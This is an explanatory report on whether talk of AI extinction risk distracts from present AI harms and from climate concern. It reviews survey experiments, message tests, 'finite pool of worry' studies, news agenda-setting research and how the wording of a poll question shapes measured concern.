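Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments saw five headlines once, which is very different from weeks of news coverage, and the published results don't show how long the effects last. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could call all of them serious, whereas an editor with one free slot or a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals,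 but notes that they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes a more cautious claim than the one in the paper's title. She says only that talking about distant dangers doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

### Lawmakers and foundations

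Institutions' actions in 2023 give mixed evidence on whether extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms. After months of such warnings, the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI in October that also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The Bletchley summit in November fits the distraction hypothesis better, because three of its four roundtables on risk concerned dangers linked to extinction and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies were already dealing with present harms.

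Foundations kept funding the groups that work on those harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised the annual amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

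Grants take months to arrange, so a change of mood in the spring might not have affected them by August. Interest in AI of every kind was also growing, so the groups could have received more money than before but less than they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers how talk of extinction might distract from AI's present harms. In one version of the argument, the talk makes AI sound powerful, which attracts hype and investment, and the hype draws attention away from those harms. The paper questions both steps. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have caused the fear of extinction. Even if the talk did attract investors, their money wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from working on bias or fraud.

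Another version of the argument is that the technology executives who have become prominent in the debate are to blame. According to the paper, executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and recommend self-regulation instead, but talk of extinction probably isn't what made them prominent.

### Whether warnings win people over

Campaigners have the opposite worry, that the warnings don't have enough effect. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed 350 Americans in seven groups of 50, and each group read or watched one news item about the danger from AI. Before and after, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the probability that AI would cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

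Average concern rose in every group, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the average probability estimate the most, by 11 percentage points. An item from *The Economist* made 52 percent of its group more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with about 30 percent for two Fox News items. More than 80 percent of the *Economist* group had some trust in their source, against 55 and 62 percent in the two Fox groups, so the researchers suggest that trusted outlets are more persuasive.

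This is weak evidence. In groups of 50, the gap between *The Economist* and Fox News is about 11 people, and the items differed in content and speakers as well as publisher. The researchers mention no control group and did not check whether the effects lasted. Participants who had just read that AI might kill everyone could also have guessed what answer the researchers expected when asked about extinction again.

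Participants' answers before they saw anything are more useful. In an earlier round, in December 2022, about 6.9 percent named AI as a possible cause of extinction. By April 2023, 12.3 percent did. That is a rise of 78 percent, not the 178 percent that the Existential Risk Observatory reports. The news of those months may have reached some people, but almost nine in ten still didn't name AI.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, doubt that extinction is a good subject for building public support, though they take the danger seriously and want the public to demand regulation. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst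 overall. The youngest adults, aged 18 to 24, ranked extinction fourth of the six themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and struggle to engage with a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives. Parents can more easily imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot than an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

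The test measures preferences between messages, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could pull down its average, as happened with mental health. The result also supports the strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, though people who fear extinction have no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail.

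Eleven months later, Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone got more than 100 million views, so a blunt message about death can attract enormous attention in the right circumstances. This doesn't refute the test, which was about what would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician.

### The finite pool of worry

Fear of AI could also make people worry less about other subjects, including the climate. Psychologists call this idea the "finite pool of worry," meaning that people can only worry so much, so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. The Association for Psychological Science credits the phrase to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who wrote about the effect in 1991, while the Climate Institute's *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change* credits it to the psychologist Elke Weber in 2006. Weber's article from that year cites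 Linville and Fischer for the underlying finding.

Weber (2006) used the idea to warn that frightening people about global warming might make them neglect other risks. Her main evidence was an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated how much they worried about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices in two imaginary growing seasons. The second season came with a forecast of bad weather, and the farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation was the same. Weber also suggested that fear of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had reduced Americans' concern about the environment.

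COVID-19 allowed a much larger test, because it frightened almost everyone at once and had nothing to do with climate policy. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 Britons in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, participants considered climate change just as serious as before. On the fourth, the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped by more than half.

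*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) also found that as people in the United States, Italy and China became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less.

Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, seems to contradict this. Using a large British panel survey, he found that the share of people naming climate change as the country's most important issue fell slightly between November 2019 and June 2020, by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The same people also moved about a quarter of a point, on a scale from 0 to 10, away from protecting the environment and towards economic growth.

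The studies measured different things. A person can worry about a virus and the climate at the same time but can name only one issue as the most important. *Did Increased Media Coverage of Climate Change and the COVID19 Pandemic* (Lampard, Graham and Jarvis, 2024) reports on four surveys of 6,082 British adults in 2021. At the start of the year, when COVID-19 restrictions were tightest, only 8 percent put climate and the environment first, compared with 16 to 19 percent later. But 89 percent were very or fairly concerned about climate change, the highest figure of the year. People's capacity to worry about climate change seems not to have been limited by the pandemic, even when fewer of them put it first.

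Other crises may work differently. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

Hoes and Gilardi came close to testing the idea with AI. If people have a finite pool of worry, extinction headlines should reduce their concern about AI's other harms, but the study found no consistent reduction. It also included questions about the importance of other social issues, which are more relevant to climate, but the main article doesn't report the answers. A direct test would be to survey the same people about climate before and after a wave of coverage like the one in September 2026. If AI has the same effect as COVID-19, climate should drop on people's lists of priorities while their worry about it barely changes.

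### Climate worry when coverage rises and falls

Lampard and colleagues also used their surveys to test whether more coverage makes people more concerned. Newspaper coverage of climate change rose sharply when Britain hosted the Glasgow summit in November 2021. The team surveyed about 2,000 people in October and another 2,000 in December. Concern had not changed significantly, nor had the share who called climate change one of the country's most important issues.

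A brief rise could have faded by December, and more than 80 percent of people were already concerned before the summit, which left little room for an increase. But the result fits agenda-setting theory, under which coverage should matter less for a danger people can see for themselves. Evensen and colleagues similarly found that people who had heard about events such as the Australian wildfires or the school strikes were no more likely than others to change their minds about how serious climate change was.

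Less coverage means fewer people come across the subject. The Reuters Institute's *Climate change and news audiences report 2025* surveyed about 1,000 internet users in each of eight countries. Across all eight, the share who had seen, read or heard climate news in the past week fell from a peak of 55 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2025. Since 2022, the figure has fallen by 15 percentage points in France, 11 in the United States and 7 in Britain. It held steady in Brazil, India and Pakistan.

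Interest in climate news barely changed in most countries, though it fell modestly in France and Germany. Roughly three quarters or more of respondents in each country said they were at least somewhat interested. The Reuters Institute suggests that people saw less climate news partly because there was less of it, especially on television. Television was the only source that lost much of its climate audience, and most of the decline was among people over 45. This pattern fits the cuts in climate airtime on American networks better than it fits some editors' belief that readers are tired of the subject.

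These figures may be too high, because people exaggerate their interest in worthy subjects. After 2022, the survey also raised its age limits in four rich countries and lowered them in India and Pakistan, so comparisons of older people across years are less reliable than the totals for each country.

Yale figures reported by Grist show a steeper decline in the United States, where the share of people who said they came across the subject in the media every week fell from 35 percent in 2022 to 17 percent in December 2025. Yet Yale's Anthony Leiserowitz says the number who are worried has hardly changed. He thinks people remember what they learned when coverage was heavier. If so, worry could decline as younger people grow up hearing less about the subject, but too slowly for a few years of polls to show it.

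### Whether the news follows the public

Coverage could also depend on what the public already thinks, because journalists read polls, interview voters and want an audience. Wlezien and Soroka (2023) tested this in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, looking at American government spending on defence, welfare and health from 1980 to 2018.

They used an annual survey that asks whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount. To measure the news, they took articles from 17 newspapers and subtracted the number of sentences about spending going down from the number about it going up. In simplified form, their equation for the news is:

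news this year = a × news last year + b × public demand for spending last year + c × change in spending last year

If b is above zero, news coverage tends to follow public concern, even after accounting for newspapers' habits and government action. Similar equations test whether public concern follows coverage and whether policy follows either.

The public's influence on the news was statistically significant. The news also seemed to influence the public, but that result could easily have been chance. Wlezien and Soroka then timed the comparison more precisely, matching each spring's survey with news from the last six months of the previous budget year. This time the news did seem to change opinion, but the result met only a looser statistical standard than researchers usually apply. The influence probably runs both ways, but the evidence that the news follows the public is stronger. Yearly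 data may also miss effects that take only days, as we would expect after a big news story.

Climate coverage has fallen since 2021 while public worry has stayed level, which doesn't fit a simple version of the theory that news follows worry. Coverage may instead follow people's priorities. Climate change ranks 24th of 25 voting issues in the Yale data, and Leiserowitz says it has dropped in the ranking because other issues, such as protecting democracy and the treatment of immigrants, have become more important to voters. An editor who covers what voters put first would cut climate stories even if voters were as worried as before.

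In *The media and public opinion react to changes in economic conditions*, Soroka, Stecula and Wlezien (2015) compared more than 30,000 newspaper stories with economic data and found that the news responds to changes in the economy, not to how good or bad it is overall. If climate news works the same way, high but steady public worry gives reporters nothing new to write about.

AI extinction fits the theory even less well. In late 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found no strong evidence that concern about extinction was growing. Opposition to data centres grew in early 2026, which may have made editors and readers more receptive to the subject. But the September coverage began with one man's resignation rather than a rise in public fear of extinction.

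### What the polls measure

Public concern about either danger can look high or low depending on the question.

| Question | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "How concerned, if at all, are you about climate change?" | Lampard and colleagues, Britain, 2021 | More than 80% very or fairly concerned |
| "What are the most important issues facing the UK today?" (up to three) | The same | 41–44% chose climate and the environment |
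| The single most important of these issues | The same | 8–19% chose climate and the environment |
| Whether people are concerned about losing control of AI | Polls from 2023 and 2025 cited by Trippenbach and colleagues | About 60% concerned |
| Three events that could cause human extinction in the next century | Existential Risk Observatory, United States, April 2023 | 12% named AI |

The last two rows come from different surveys, but a gap this large mostly reflects how the question was asked. When a pollster brings up losing control of AI, many people agree that it is worrying, but far fewer think of it themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which both experts and the public considered an AI catastrophe unlikely. People can worry about a catastrophe without expecting it, as they can with a plane crash.

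In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, polled about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They ranked AI as a less important problem than climate change, war, mental health and unemployment. When asked about particular effects of AI, 60 percent were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs.

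Support for climate action can also fall while worry about the climate holds steady. Ipsos' *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies* reports a sharp fall in both urgency and support. Even among Green Party voters, support for one proposed food tax dropped from 71 to 58 percent between 2024 and 2025. A newspaper could use the Yale figures to report that the public is as worried as ever, or the Ipsos figures to report that the public is becoming less supportive of climate policy. Both reports could be accurate, because the surveys measured different things.

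These polls all predate Coxon's resignation, so they can't show how the coverage that followed affected concern about AI or the climate. Pollsters can use them as a baseline only by repeating the same questions. For example, a new poll in which 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI would match the earlier figure and suggest little change, but if 60 percent named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction, that would be about five times the share in April 2023.
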